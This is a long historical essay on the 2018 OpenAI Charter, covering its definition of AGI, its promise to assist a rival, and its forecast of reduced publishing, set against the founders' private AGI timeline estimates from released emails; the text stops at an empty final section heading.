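# How soon the 2018 OpenAI Charter expected AGI, and what became of the promises built on that expectation

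## What the Charter promised

The OpenAI Charter is a one-page statement of principles that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, published on April 9, 2018. It set out how the laboratory would behave while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI systems that do most paid work better than people do. No such system existed in 2018. Although OpenAI wanted to build AGI first, it promised to stop competing and help if a careful rival came close before it did. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026.

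How much the promise to step aside for a rival meant depends a good deal on how soon OpenAI thought AGI might arrive, because such a promise is easier to make if AGI is fifty years away than if it is five. The Charter also warns about a rushed final race and predicts that OpenAI will publish less of its research. Its wording is guarded and stops short of saying that AGI was close, although these passages can be read that way.

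### OpenAI in the spring of 2018

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and a small group of researchers and engineers launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, and it was still a nonprofit in the spring of 2018. That April, Jack Clark, its strategy and communications director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that its work included new algorithms, tools for other researchers, policy work, AI safety research, and a system that could beat human champions at the strategy game Dota 2 (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). In an email to Musk that January, Brockman put the staff at about 40 at the start of 2017 and hoped for 100 by the end of 2018. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles correspondence made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

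OpenAI's leaders were worried about competition from Google, which owned DeepMind, the London laboratory behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and ran a second research group called Google Brain. On January 31, 2018, Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a count of the papers each institution had submitted to a leading deep-learning conference. Google had 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had between 20 and 30 each. Within the hour, Musk wrote to his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google." Brockman disagreed with using papers as the measure, since OpenAI did not encourage its people to write them, but he agreed that OpenAI had to change course.

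Karpathy wrote again just before midnight. He put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at around $250 million, excluding computing costs, and doubted that OpenAI in its existing form could ever raise money on Google's scale. The most promising option he could think of was to attach OpenAI to Tesla. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and endorsed it.

Three weeks later, on February 20, OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk would leave the board but continue to donate and advise. It explained that Tesla's growing focus on AI might otherwise create a conflict of interest. Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, repeated this explanation in Fortune the next day. OpenAI later wrote more bluntly that Musk had left saying that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build it himself. OpenAI published that account during a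 legal fight with him, so it deserves some caution, though it fits the emails of January and February well enough. On March 25 Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that he was "still technically on the board" and should send a one-line resignation effective February 20.

The remaining directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In the February announcement, OpenAI had also promised to set out the principles for its next phase "in the coming months." The Charter appeared seven weeks later.

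OpenAI published the Charter on April 9, 2018. Anna Jobin and colleagues give that date in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which catalogues 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and classes OpenAI as a nonprofit. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) came out the next day. Sutskever told The Next Web that OpenAI had found little precedent for an organization trying to make the long-term impact of AI go well. He said that its capabilities, safety and policy teams had each contributed to the principles, and that OpenAI had worked with other institutions to make sure the principles seemed right to outsiders too.

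### The definition of AGI and the four headings

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In the Charter's opening sentence OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The words "highly autonomous" exclude tools that need a person to steer them at every step. "Outperform" puts the bar above merely matching a human worker, while "most" leaves room for jobs that people still do better. The yardstick is economic, so a system could qualify without being conscious or thinking in a humanlike way. (The Next Web's article drifted into talk of "sentient AI," which the definition does not require.)

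OpenAI did not explain whether "most" in its definition refers to occupations, hours worked or wages paid, whether physical labour counts, or who would decide that a system had met the definition. So two people can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, or nearly AGI.

The Charter then says that OpenAI would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. This leads into the promise to assist a rival.

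The Charter groups its principles under four headings. Under "Broadly distributed benefits," OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power." It says it owes its primary fiduciary duty to humanity, meaning that it must put humanity's interests first. It also expects to need "substantial resources," and promises to keep conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders from compromising broad benefit. "Long-term safety" covers research on making AGI safe, the warning about a race and the promise to assist a rival. Under "Technical leadership," OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. "Cooperative orientation" covers working with other institutions and providing public goods, and includes the passage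 on publishing.

The Charter's aims of leadership and safety are in tension, because a laboratory that insists on staying at the frontier adds to the competition it is worried about. The promise to assist a rival is the only part of the Charter that specifies when OpenAI would give up the lead.

### The race, the assist clause and publishing

OpenAI worries in the Charter that the last stage of AGI development could turn into a race "without time for adequate safety precautions." When several developers are all near AGI, one that stops to test a system risks losing to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to cut safety work even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. The concern is about having too little time in that last stage, however far off it might be.

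Brockman had put the same thought to Musk in rougher words in a January 31 email, writing that OpenAI should make clear it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race." He also wrote that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity," a line that reappears in the Charter with little change. Both statements come under the label "Moral high ground," which Brockman called OpenAI's biggest tool. His concern may well have been sincere, but he was also thinking about how others saw the laboratory.

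The Charter presents the assist clause as a consequence of the race warning, introducing it with "Therefore." If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project." The project must meet both conditions, but the Charter doesn't define them. "Value-aligned" presumably means sharing OpenAI's aim of broad benefit, with OpenAI as the judge. A reckless project in the lead would not trigger the clause, and the Charter includes no plan for that case.

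The Charter did not specify what assisting a rival would involve and left the details to "case-by-case agreements." The Next Web's reporter took the clause to mean that OpenAI would "back off and discontinue its research," but the text does not require that, since OpenAI could assist a rival by continuing its research on the rival's behalf. In a March 2019 post, OpenAI described the commitment as a willingness to merge with a value-aligned organization, even if investors received less or nothing.

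The Charter makes a firm commitment to stop competing but defines only loosely when that commitment takes effect. A "typical triggering condition might be," OpenAI wrote, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years," meaning that someone judges the rival project more likely than not to build AGI within two years. The Charter does not specify who makes that judgment. The words "typical" and "might be" also make the condition an illustration, so OpenAI could choose a different threshold in a particular case without contradicting its own text.

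The publishing provision is a forecast with no date or threshold. OpenAI said it published most of its AI research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future," while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Clark gave Congress a fair idea of these concerns. OpenAI had just co-written a report on malicious uses of AI, and he wanted developers to "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially repurposed for negative uses."

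OpenAI's founders had privately discussed publishing less more than two years before the Charter. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup." That March, Brockman got Musk's approval for a milder reply to a Wired fact-checker, which said that giving research away was best for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The Charter gives safety and security as the reasons for publishing less, rather than progress toward AI as Sutskever had, so a reader cannot infer from the provision alone that OpenAI thinks AGI is near when it publishes less.

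### What a timeline is

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. A year alone is ambiguous, because "AGI by 2030" may mean that the speaker is nearly certain or merely cannot rule it out. Probabilities by date are clearer, such as a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. A full timeline gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each date of interest. A timeline is short if it gives a substantial chance that AGI will arrive within about ten years of the estimate.

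Someone can hold a short timeline for years without ever thinking that the assist clause applies. Musk is a rough example. In February 2016 he wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" might not pass 50 percent in two to three years, but would likely pass 10 percent. If "a deep mind" means something like AGI, that is a very short timeline, but it would still not meet the Charter's condition of more than 50 percent within two years.

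### The draft of April 2

Altman sent Musk a complete draft of the principles on April 2, 2018, a week before publication, and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later.

The draft in *OpenAI Email Archives* is almost identical to the published text. The published version changes "assiduously" to "diligently" in the passage on conflicts of interest, tidies a few hyphens and spells out the "2" in "2 years." The race warning, the assist clause and the publishing provision are otherwise the same word for word. The only substantive change is to the definition of AGI. Altman's draft referred to systems that outperform humans at most "economically-valuable creative work," and the final version drops "creative." Musk did not request that change in his two-word reply.

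The edit is not evidence that OpenAI changed its mind about timing, because it is hard to say whether it made the definition easier or harder to meet. If creative work is the last thing machines learn to do well, a definition that counts all work is easier to meet, because a system could qualify by doing routine jobs. But all work plausibly includes driving, nursing and construction. On that reading the published definition is harder to meet, since software could excel at design and writing long before robots can do a builder's job.

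The Charter's only direct statement about timing, "The timeline to AGI remains uncertain," is in the introductory note above the principles. OpenAI's own people seem to have treated this note as separate from the principles, since Clark left it out when he reprinted the Charter for Congress nine days after its release. In a mirrored archive copy of OpenAI's page from November 2022, the note begins "We're releasing a charter," which sounds like text written for the launch. The timing sentence's absence from Altman's draft may therefore not mean that OpenAI added it late to cool expectations.

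"Uncertain" can also describe very different estimates. A person who gives AGI a 40 percent chance within ten years is uncertain, and so is a person who gives it 4 percent. Being unsure of a date is different from having no estimate. The Next Web's reporter wrote that the company "doesn't have a current timeline for AGI," but several of the founders had been trading estimates in private since at least 2016. The Charter would make equal sense coming from people who expected AGI soon or from people who thought it was probably decades away and wanted rules in place in case they were wrong. Working out which view its writers held means comparing what they told one another with what they told the public, which don't always match.

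## 2015 to 2017: how watching computing power shortened the founders' estimates

On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk to ask whether Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he ran, should start "a Manhattan Project for AI." He thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that, if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI." *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces both emails. Neither includes an estimate of how long this would take, and both are consistent with Altman expecting it to take decades.

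Karpathy publicly gave a rough, long timescale. In an interview for *Inside OpenAI* (Fan, 2015), within days of the launch that December, he said that human-level AI was mostly a question of "when" rather than "if," but he saw no threat from AI over the next five or ten years beyond the problems that come with more automation. He reasoned that image-recognition networks already did much of what the brain's visual cortex does, and that the visual cortex is around 30 percent of the whole cortex, so he didn't see why researchers couldn't make good progress on the rest over "several decades." He also said his probability distribution for the timing was fairly wide, and that even a 1 percent chance of something groundbreaking would be scary if a few companies had a monopoly on it.

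Two months later, Musk privately made a far more aggressive estimate, that DeepMind's chances would likely pass 10 percent within two to three years. So the founders started with different timelines, and at least one had a very short timeline before OpenAI had produced any notable results.

### Openness as a policy for the early years

At its launch OpenAI promised to make its results public and its patents royalty-free, according to *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015), an article in the online magazine Backchannel. In private, Altman had never proposed to release everything. In June 2015 he expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't." In November he told Musk that he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

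This was not much of a secret. Karpathy told Fan that OpenAI was "not obligated to share everything" and that its name was a misnomer in that sense, though sharing was the default.

Sutskever's email of January 2, 2016, about becoming less open was a reply to an unnamed critic who had written to Musk. The critic said OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world, and linked to Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued that openness is a good policy only if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. In that case, many developers end up with AIs of about equal strength, and nobody can seize power by having the only one. He was more worried about a "hard takeoff," in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. If that happens and the designs are public,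 a developer who stops to work on safety loses to the most careless person with a copy.

Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour, largely accepting the argument. He wanted to share less later on because, if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science.

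He conceded that sharing everything might keep helping recruitment into the medium term, which mattered a great deal to the founders at this point. Brockman had wanted the launch announcement to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire, and three days before the launch Musk had written that the announcement's whole point was "to attract top talent."

Brockman's draft reply to Wired in March 2016 described the same policy but justified it by its benefit to the world, with no mention of hiring. Wired had also asked whether getting sophisticated AI into as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection against a malicious system. Brockman wrote that many agents of similar ability could keep one bad actor in check, though he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. This argument for openness assumes slow progress, which Sutskever had not been willing to rely on two months earlier.

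The January email later became evidence in a dispute over whether OpenAI had failed to live up to its name. In March 2024, OpenAI quoted it to argue that Musk had always known the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI (OpenAI, 2024). The emails support that claim, but the quotation in the body of the post ends just before the words about recruitment, which are the least flattering part.

The email is weak evidence about timing. Sutskever tied secrecy to progress toward AI but gave no dates. He thought full sharing might still be right in the medium term, which suggests, if anything, that he did not expect OpenAI to be close to AI within a year or two.

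### The charge that OpenAI would start a race

Other critics objected to OpenAI's existence, whatever it published. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 essay on the forum LessWrong, took this position soon after Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI that came with a board seat for Karnofsky.

The essay considers two cases. In the first, OpenAI and DeepMind are doing research that leads toward superintelligence. Before OpenAI existed, DeepMind had a comfortable lead and could have slowed down near the end to check its work. With a credible competitor close behind, it would face pressure to cut safety work, a risk the Charter later warned of. The pressure would be stronger because each laboratory would trust itself more than the other. Publishing results would also help other competitors, some of whom might care less about safety than either laboratory. In the second case,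 which the essay treats as more likely, neither laboratory's work has much to do with superintelligence, and OpenAI does harm by drawing money and attention away from groups working directly on how to control such a system.

Readers replied with several defences. One was that a monopoly held by Google or a government was the greater danger. Another was that a laboratory that works in the open gives its rivals less reason to suspect a secret breakthrough, and so less reason to race or sabotage it. One reader doubted that the race between OpenAI and DeepMind was the important one, and expected the real contest to be between secret American and Chinese government projects. Another, who had talked to people at OpenAI, reported that they considered themselves less open than the name suggested. This weakens the objection about helping careless competitors but does not address the rivalry with DeepMind.

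OpenAI's founders do not seem to have answered the race objection directly in the released emails, but Altman implied an answer in his first message. If somebody will build AGI regardless, declining to compete only leaves the outcome to Google. Musk made a similar case in 2026, when he testified that he had started OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, according to Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*. Karpathy was more candid about the drawbacks. Asked in 2015 whether OpenAI was comfortable as a gatekeeper for the field, he called it a "lesser evil" argument and added, "I think it's still bad."

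The critics were at least right that OpenAI's arrival would intensify competition. On launch day Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and asked to raise pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year each. By February 2016 Musk was writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or get whipped. This was a contest over researchers, and it is not evidence that either laboratory had cut its safety work. (OpenAI hardly had any to cut at first, since Karpathy told Fan that it was not yet actively working on AI safety.)

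The 2018 assist clause partly addressed the objection by committing OpenAI to stop racing at the point where racing is most dangerous. Nothing in the emails links the clause to the 2017 essay, though the founders had known of this kind of criticism since at least January 2016.

### From missing ideas to missing hardware

In February 2016 Sutskever thought that ideas were the main obstacle to AGI. Musk had suggested that AI needed only to master "concepts," which didn't sound very hard to him. Sutskever disagreed, saying that researchers also had to work out how a system could learn without labelled examples, apply what it learned from one task to another, and keep learning over a lifetime. They were "doing pretty badly with language right now." Computers might be too slow as well, he wrote, "but we can't tell." He thought big clusters of machines were worth having but mattered less than talented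 people. He didn't say when he expected any of these problems to be solved.

By mid-2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about clusters. OpenAI (2024) dates the change to early that year, when work on the game Dota 2 used far more computing power than the team had expected. Sutskever explained his reasoning to Musk in an update on June 12. A laboratory can use a large cluster to run many experiments side by side, or to run one very large experiment quickly. Until shortly before then, only the first had been practical, so a university group with a few machines could run an experiment as big as any of Google's, but not as many of them. Then several groups learned to combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training neural networks) and hundreds of ordinary processors on a single experiment. This let them run an experiment 100 times bigger than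 one machine could handle in about the same time.

Sutskever attributed 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. If that was right, a small cluster was a severe handicap. He estimated that the minimum cluster size needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times, and said OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. A single Dota experiment on a simplified two-player game already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and the full five-against-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger.

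The same update named self-play as a method that could use all this computing power. In self-play, a program improves by competing against copies of itself. Its opponent is always about as good as it is, so it always faces a challenge, and simple rules can produce very complicated strategies. Sutskever called self-play "a key path to AGI." This approach makes hardware look even more valuable, because the program generates its own training experience and the main limit is how much computing power a laboratory can afford.

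### The forecast of July 12, 2017

A month later Sutskever turned these observations into a forecast, which he sent to Musk and Brockman under the subject line "The business of building AGI."

He began by saying that people think AI is hard because clever people have worked on it for decades and failed. But he argued that the previous five years had shown that neural networks, one of the field's earliest and simplest ideas, had been right all along and had lacked only modern hardware. Past failures might therefore be due more to slow computers than to the difficulty of the problem.

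He also wrote, as a rule of thumb, that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. He attributed this to human psychology. If a run takes longer, researchers can't keep everything in their heads and improve the design, and if it takes less time, they just train a bigger model. So the largest model a laboratory can train in about a week limits what it can discover, and faster hardware raises that limit. He compared AI to particle physics, where cleverness can't make up for an accelerator that is too small.

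He then predicted that hardware for neural networks would get ten times faster each year for the next four to five years, a total gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times. Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling every two years, would give a gain of only about 4 to 6 times over the same period. He expected the speedup to come from new chips designed to do many calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks well.

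From this he estimated that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment could use so much computing power that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI," given the right algorithm. He expected that finding the algorithm would take another 2 to 4 years of experiments with that much computing power, in a simulation where agents compete with one another. Counting from July 2017, the total of 6 to 8 years gives mid-2023 to mid-2025.

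That range is best read as the early end of what he expected. "In as little as four years" is a minimum, and he attached no probability to "an actual chance," so any exact percentage would be a guess. But he was confident about the hardest part, writing that finding the algorithm "will actually happen" within the 2 to 4 years. It seems fair to call this a short timeline, since he gave AGI what sounds like a substantial chance of arriving within eight years.

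The email also includes a long caveat that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas," which Sutskever listed as questions. How can a system use its understanding of one thing to learn another, such as going from counting to multiplying to word problems? How do you build one that is curious, or that looks for deep causes as a scientist does? How can it cope with situations unlike those it was trained on? These overlap heavily with his list from February 2016, so he did not think researchers had solved them in the meantime. But he now saw them as less of an obstacle, writing that with enough hardware, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found."

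This is probably the weakest step in the argument. A few years in which better hardware made old ideas work is not much evidence that better hardware will produce new ones on a predictable timeline. The comparison with physics doesn't support his argument either. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider and found the Higgs boson with it, but did not then quickly figure out how the universe works. The 7-to-10-day rule is also questionable, since developers of later language models were willing to train them for weeks or months. That mistake would make the forecast too cautious, because longer runs let a laboratory train bigger models on the same chips.

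Sutskever also had "reason to believe" that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware, with spending rising exponentially each year. He asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for the equipment and $5 million to $6 million to run it over the next year. He estimated that Google Brain already had around 100,000 GPUs.

### How the predictions turned out

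Sutskever predicted that within three years, by July 2020, robotics would be "completely solved," AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem, and AIs would consistently win programming competitions. He also predicted convincing chatbots, though none that would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

Robotics most clearly fell short of expectations. In October 2019, OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube, but the hand failed on most attempts at the hardest scrambles. OpenAI later closed its robotics team. Getting robots to do general physical work in unfamiliar places remains a research problem in 2026.

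The theorem Sutskever predicted came more than five years late. Around the turn of 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs of open problems, including a few that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed decades earlier. Sutskever presumably meant a learning system, because a conventional theorem-proving program had already settled the Robbins conjecture, then over sixty years old, in 1996.

Winning programming contests took about as long. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that its models had solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, which no human team managed. That is a reasonable date for when AI reached the level he described, though a single contest doesn't show that it wins "consistently."

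His prediction about chatbots was his most accurate. In December 2018 Altman still only hoped that OpenAI could produce "a good dialogue bot" the following year. Language models could hold a passable conversation by mid-2020, and OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. The prediction was either roughly on time or about two years late, depending on what counts as convincing. He was also right that no chatbot would have passed a serious Turing test by 2020.

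Sutskever was therefore too optimistic about three of the four, though he was right to expect dramatic progress in all of them except perhaps robotics. Adding the five-year delay in programming and mathematics to his dates for AGI gives 2028 to 2030. If the delay was instead proportional, with three years becoming about eight, his dates move to roughly 2034 to 2039. Both methods are crude, and I wouldn't put much weight on either result.

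The hardware forecast was wrong about chips. Nvidia's leading data-center chip of 2022 was roughly eight times as fast at neural-network arithmetic as its 2017 model, not 10,000 times. Laboratories ran much larger experiments mainly by buying more chips and running them together for longer, so progress depended on money even more than Sutskever had suggested.

No developer had announced a system that met the Charter's definition of AGI by July 2025, when Sutskever's window closed. He seems to have believed by the summer of 2023 that AGI was imminent. Slashdot's excerpt of an article adapted from the book *Empire of AI* attributes this account to Geoffrey Hinton, his former doctoral adviser, and another person.

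### A forecast written to a funder

Sutskever had a reason to make AGI sound near. Musk was OpenAI's most prominent donor, and Altman had asked him in February 2016 for $20 million a year for three years, according to The Tech Emails Files, an online index of exhibits from the trial. The new GPUs alone would have cost most of one year's payment. The case in the July email ends with funding, described as "the biggest piece that's outside of our direct control." Musk was also easy to persuade of a short timeline, since his own estimate had been shorter than Sutskever's in 2016.

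Still, Sutskever made other forecasts that summer that Musk could check within weeks, which someone knowingly exaggerating would be unlikely to do. In June he said OpenAI would solve one-on-one Dota in a month, and its program beat the world's best players on August 11. In July he said the physical robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube in September, but that demonstration was still on Altman's list of things to release in December 2018. He also promised that by the end of August OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to fool a neural network. Researchers are still working on that problem. These forecasts look more like sincere overconfidence than salesmanship, although the two are hard to separate in a founder who needs money.

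Sutskever and Brockman gave better evidence that they sincerely believed in AGI when acting on that belief put OpenAI's funding at risk. In August and September 2017 they negotiated with Musk over a for-profit company that could raise far more money. Zilis recorded that their one non-negotiable demand was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. On September 20 they told Musk that his terms could let him become a dictator if he chose to. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

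In the same email they admitted that they had kept quiet earlier because they were thinking about financial returns two or three years away. They compared this to AI experts who dismiss safety because they "don't really believe that they'll build AGI." So even that summer, they had not always acted on their belief. They were willing to risk losing their main funder over who would control AGI, which suggests they thought their own company had a real chance of building it, but they would have had reason to do the same whether they expected it in 2025 or 2040. The July email is the only one from these years in which Sutskever gave dates, and by January 2018 Brockman was giving potential donors a looser estimate of ten years or less.

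## January to December 2018: what OpenAI's people believed as the Charter appeared

On January 31, 2018, Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Brockman replied about nine hours later with a plan for a much bigger laboratory, in an email that appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that he and Sutskever could "convince reputable people that AGI can really happen in the next ≤10 years." He added that these people were willing to donate and even keener to invest.

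Brockman's message is the closest thing in the released correspondence to a dated estimate from OpenAI's own staff in the weeks before the Charter, but it is loose. He was describing what he could get donors to believe, and "can really happen" fits a 10 percent chance about as well as a 60 percent chance. He was also writing to a funder who had just threatened to cut his own involvement to almost nothing, so he had no reason to sound doubtful. Still, Sutskever's forecast from the previous July falls within the same ten years. Both men probably did think AGI could arrive in that time, though it's unclear how likely they thought it was.

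### A forerunner of the assist clause

Brockman wanted OpenAI to build its own AI chips and a massive data center within three years, and to grow to 900 people by the end of 2020. (It had about 100 in March 2019.) He thought self-play offered a credible path, and that only "a small but finite number of limitations" stopped neural networks from learning with as little experience as a person needs. He also believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes," within the same three years.

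By his two estimates, if OpenAI solved safety by early 2021 and AGI took the full ten years, the solution would be ready about seven years before AGI. So his worry about a "down-to-the-wire race" seems to have been that developers would skip known precautions to save time, rather than that AGI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe.

The safety estimate was far too optimistic. OpenAI was more modest in public. In April 2018, Clark told Congress that the flaws of new AI systems "continue to befuddle and challenge researchers," and that more research might deal with some of them.

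Brockman also told Musk that OpenAI needed to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan meaning that living under communism was better than dying in a nuclear war. In Brockman's version, losing the race to AGI was better than winning it recklessly, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

This is the closest known forerunner of the assist clause, which Altman sent Musk in finished form nine weeks later. Both texts start from a fear of racing and conclude that OpenAI should be prepared to lose. The link is an inference, though, because Brockman did not propose helping a rival or mention a threshold, and none of the released emails show how one text led to the other.

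The slogan is also broader than the clause. For the people who used it, "red" was a bad outcome they would accept to avoid a worse one. Applied to AI, that would mean giving way even to a rival whose aims OpenAI disliked. The Charter commits OpenAI to giving way only to a value-aligned and safety-conscious project, and it is doubtful that the people who wrote it thought the project most likely to lead qualified. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk that they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship." If they still thought so in April 2018, the clause did not cover the rival that worried them most. They could have expected AGI within ten years and still thought it unlikely that the promise would require them to give way.

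In his email of January 31, Karpathy also wrote that he suspected computing power was necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient," since the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s. He argued that OpenAI might be helping Google for free by publishing its work, because anyone could quickly copy a published algorithm but few could match Google's scale. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever, so they had seen a competitive reason to publish less two months before they gave safety and security as their reasons for doing so in the Charter.

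By March 25 Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times their money if OpenAI built some form of money-making AGI. Zilis reported that the companies seemed willing "just for access reasons," so their interest is weak evidence that anyone outside OpenAI shared its timeline. OpenAI wrote its promise to stop competing while seeking investors who would lose money if it ever kept that promise.

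### Who wrote the Charter

OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018 without naming an author. Its introductory note describes the text as a strategy refined over two years with feedback from many people inside and outside OpenAI. At the start of those two years, Sutskever still thought that missing ideas mattered more than missing hardware. Some of the Charter's principles may therefore date from when the founders had no firm timeline for AGI, and others from after the summer of 2017, when at least one founder had one.

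Brockman seems to have done much of the detailed work on the Charter. He recited lines of it from memory to the journalist Karen Hao, who profiled OpenAI for MIT Technology Review in February 2020, and told her he had spent a lot of time getting them exactly right. Hao traced the document to March 2017, when Brockman and a few colleagues began drafting an internal plan for reaching AGI. They soon concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to keep up with the growth in computing power. Brockman told her that they then spent a long time revising the principles with employees to find ones that would hold even if OpenAI changed its structure.

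On this account, the Charter came out of planning for AGI by people who were thinking about growth in computing power. That is some evidence that the Charter reflected a view about timing as well as values, but an organization might plan this way for a goal it expected to take thirty years.

The assist clause may have had a different champion in Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI in 2018 and later co-founded Anthropic. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, his private notes show that he advocated what he called a "merge and assist" clause. This is weak evidence that the idea began with him, because it comes from a summary of an article about his own notes, and he now runs a competitor to OpenAI. It is easy to believe that he pushed for the clause, and this doesn't conflict with Brockman's email, since the two colleagues could each have argued for it.

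Amodei's role makes the link between the clause and timelines less certain, because someone responsible for safety might want the promise in case AGI arrived early, even if he thought that unlikely. Brockman and Sutskever left some record of when they expected AGI, but Amodei's notes, as summarized, include no date from 2018.

### Clark in public, Altman in private

Clark reprinted the Charter in his testimony to Congress on April 18 and described it as governing how OpenAI approached its mission. He also hoped other companies would publicly commit to standards of their own.

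Outside the enclosed text, Clark did not mention AGI. He described OpenAI's goal as making sure that "powerful artificial intelligence" benefits humanity. As evidence of progress, he cited image recognition, where accuracy on a standard test had risen from about 85 percent in 2012 to around 98 percent five years later, and computers' ability to create realistic fake pictures, audio and video. Because these advances used the same basic methods, many of them in the public domain, he expected progress, "if anything," to accelerate.

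The only dated forecasts Clark cited were other people's estimates of jobs lost and created by 2020 or 2030. He asked for more PhD fellowships, retraining programs and public competitions, and for a government agency to measure progress in AI. These requests suit someone who expects AI to change the labour market over a decade or two better than someone who thinks machines might do most paid work within ten years and wants Congress to know it. Clark may not have shared Brockman's estimate, or he may have judged that a congressional hearing was the wrong place for it.

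Five days later, on April 23, Zilis sent Musk an update based on a conversation with Altman. In the update, also included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, she wrote that the full five-against-five version of Dota was going better than expected, and that the bot's sharp improvement was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

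This is second-hand at best. Staff talked to Altman, Altman talked to Zilis, and Zilis hedged with "apparently." She gave no names or dates, so the change could have been from forty years to thirty or from ten to seven. Altman also hoped to close a first round of investment within four to six weeks, which gave him a motive to pass on exciting news. The note came two weeks after the Charter was published, so it can't show what people believed when they wrote the Charter. If anything, it suggests that some of them expected AGI later then than they did at the end of April.

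In June, OpenAI publicly explained why Dota might change someone's mind. Its researchers, like most in the field, had assumed that a game in which early choices bring results half an hour later would need new methods for long-term planning. Instead they ran an existing algorithm on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores, and the program played about 180 years of games against itself each day. They concluded that they had underestimated existing algorithms, at least when run at sufficient scale. This supported Sutskever's bet that hardware mattered more than missing ideas.

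But Dota is an easier test of that bet than most paid work would be, because a computer can simulate the game at little expense, score it automatically and replay it without limit. The bots also lost both their matches against professionals at the world championship that August. Altman's other prediction in Zilis's note was that OpenAI would soon beat *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which players rarely score and so get little feedback. OpenAI beat the average human score on it in October without showing the program how people play, so he was a little early but basically right.

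Sutskever made a similar argument that year in a lecture for an MIT course on AGI. He conjectured that general intelligence could emerge in a society of competing and cooperating agents, and that if the experience with Dota carried over, their abilities would grow very quickly. The idea matches one in his private email of July 2017, but the lecture gave no dates.

### AI and Compute

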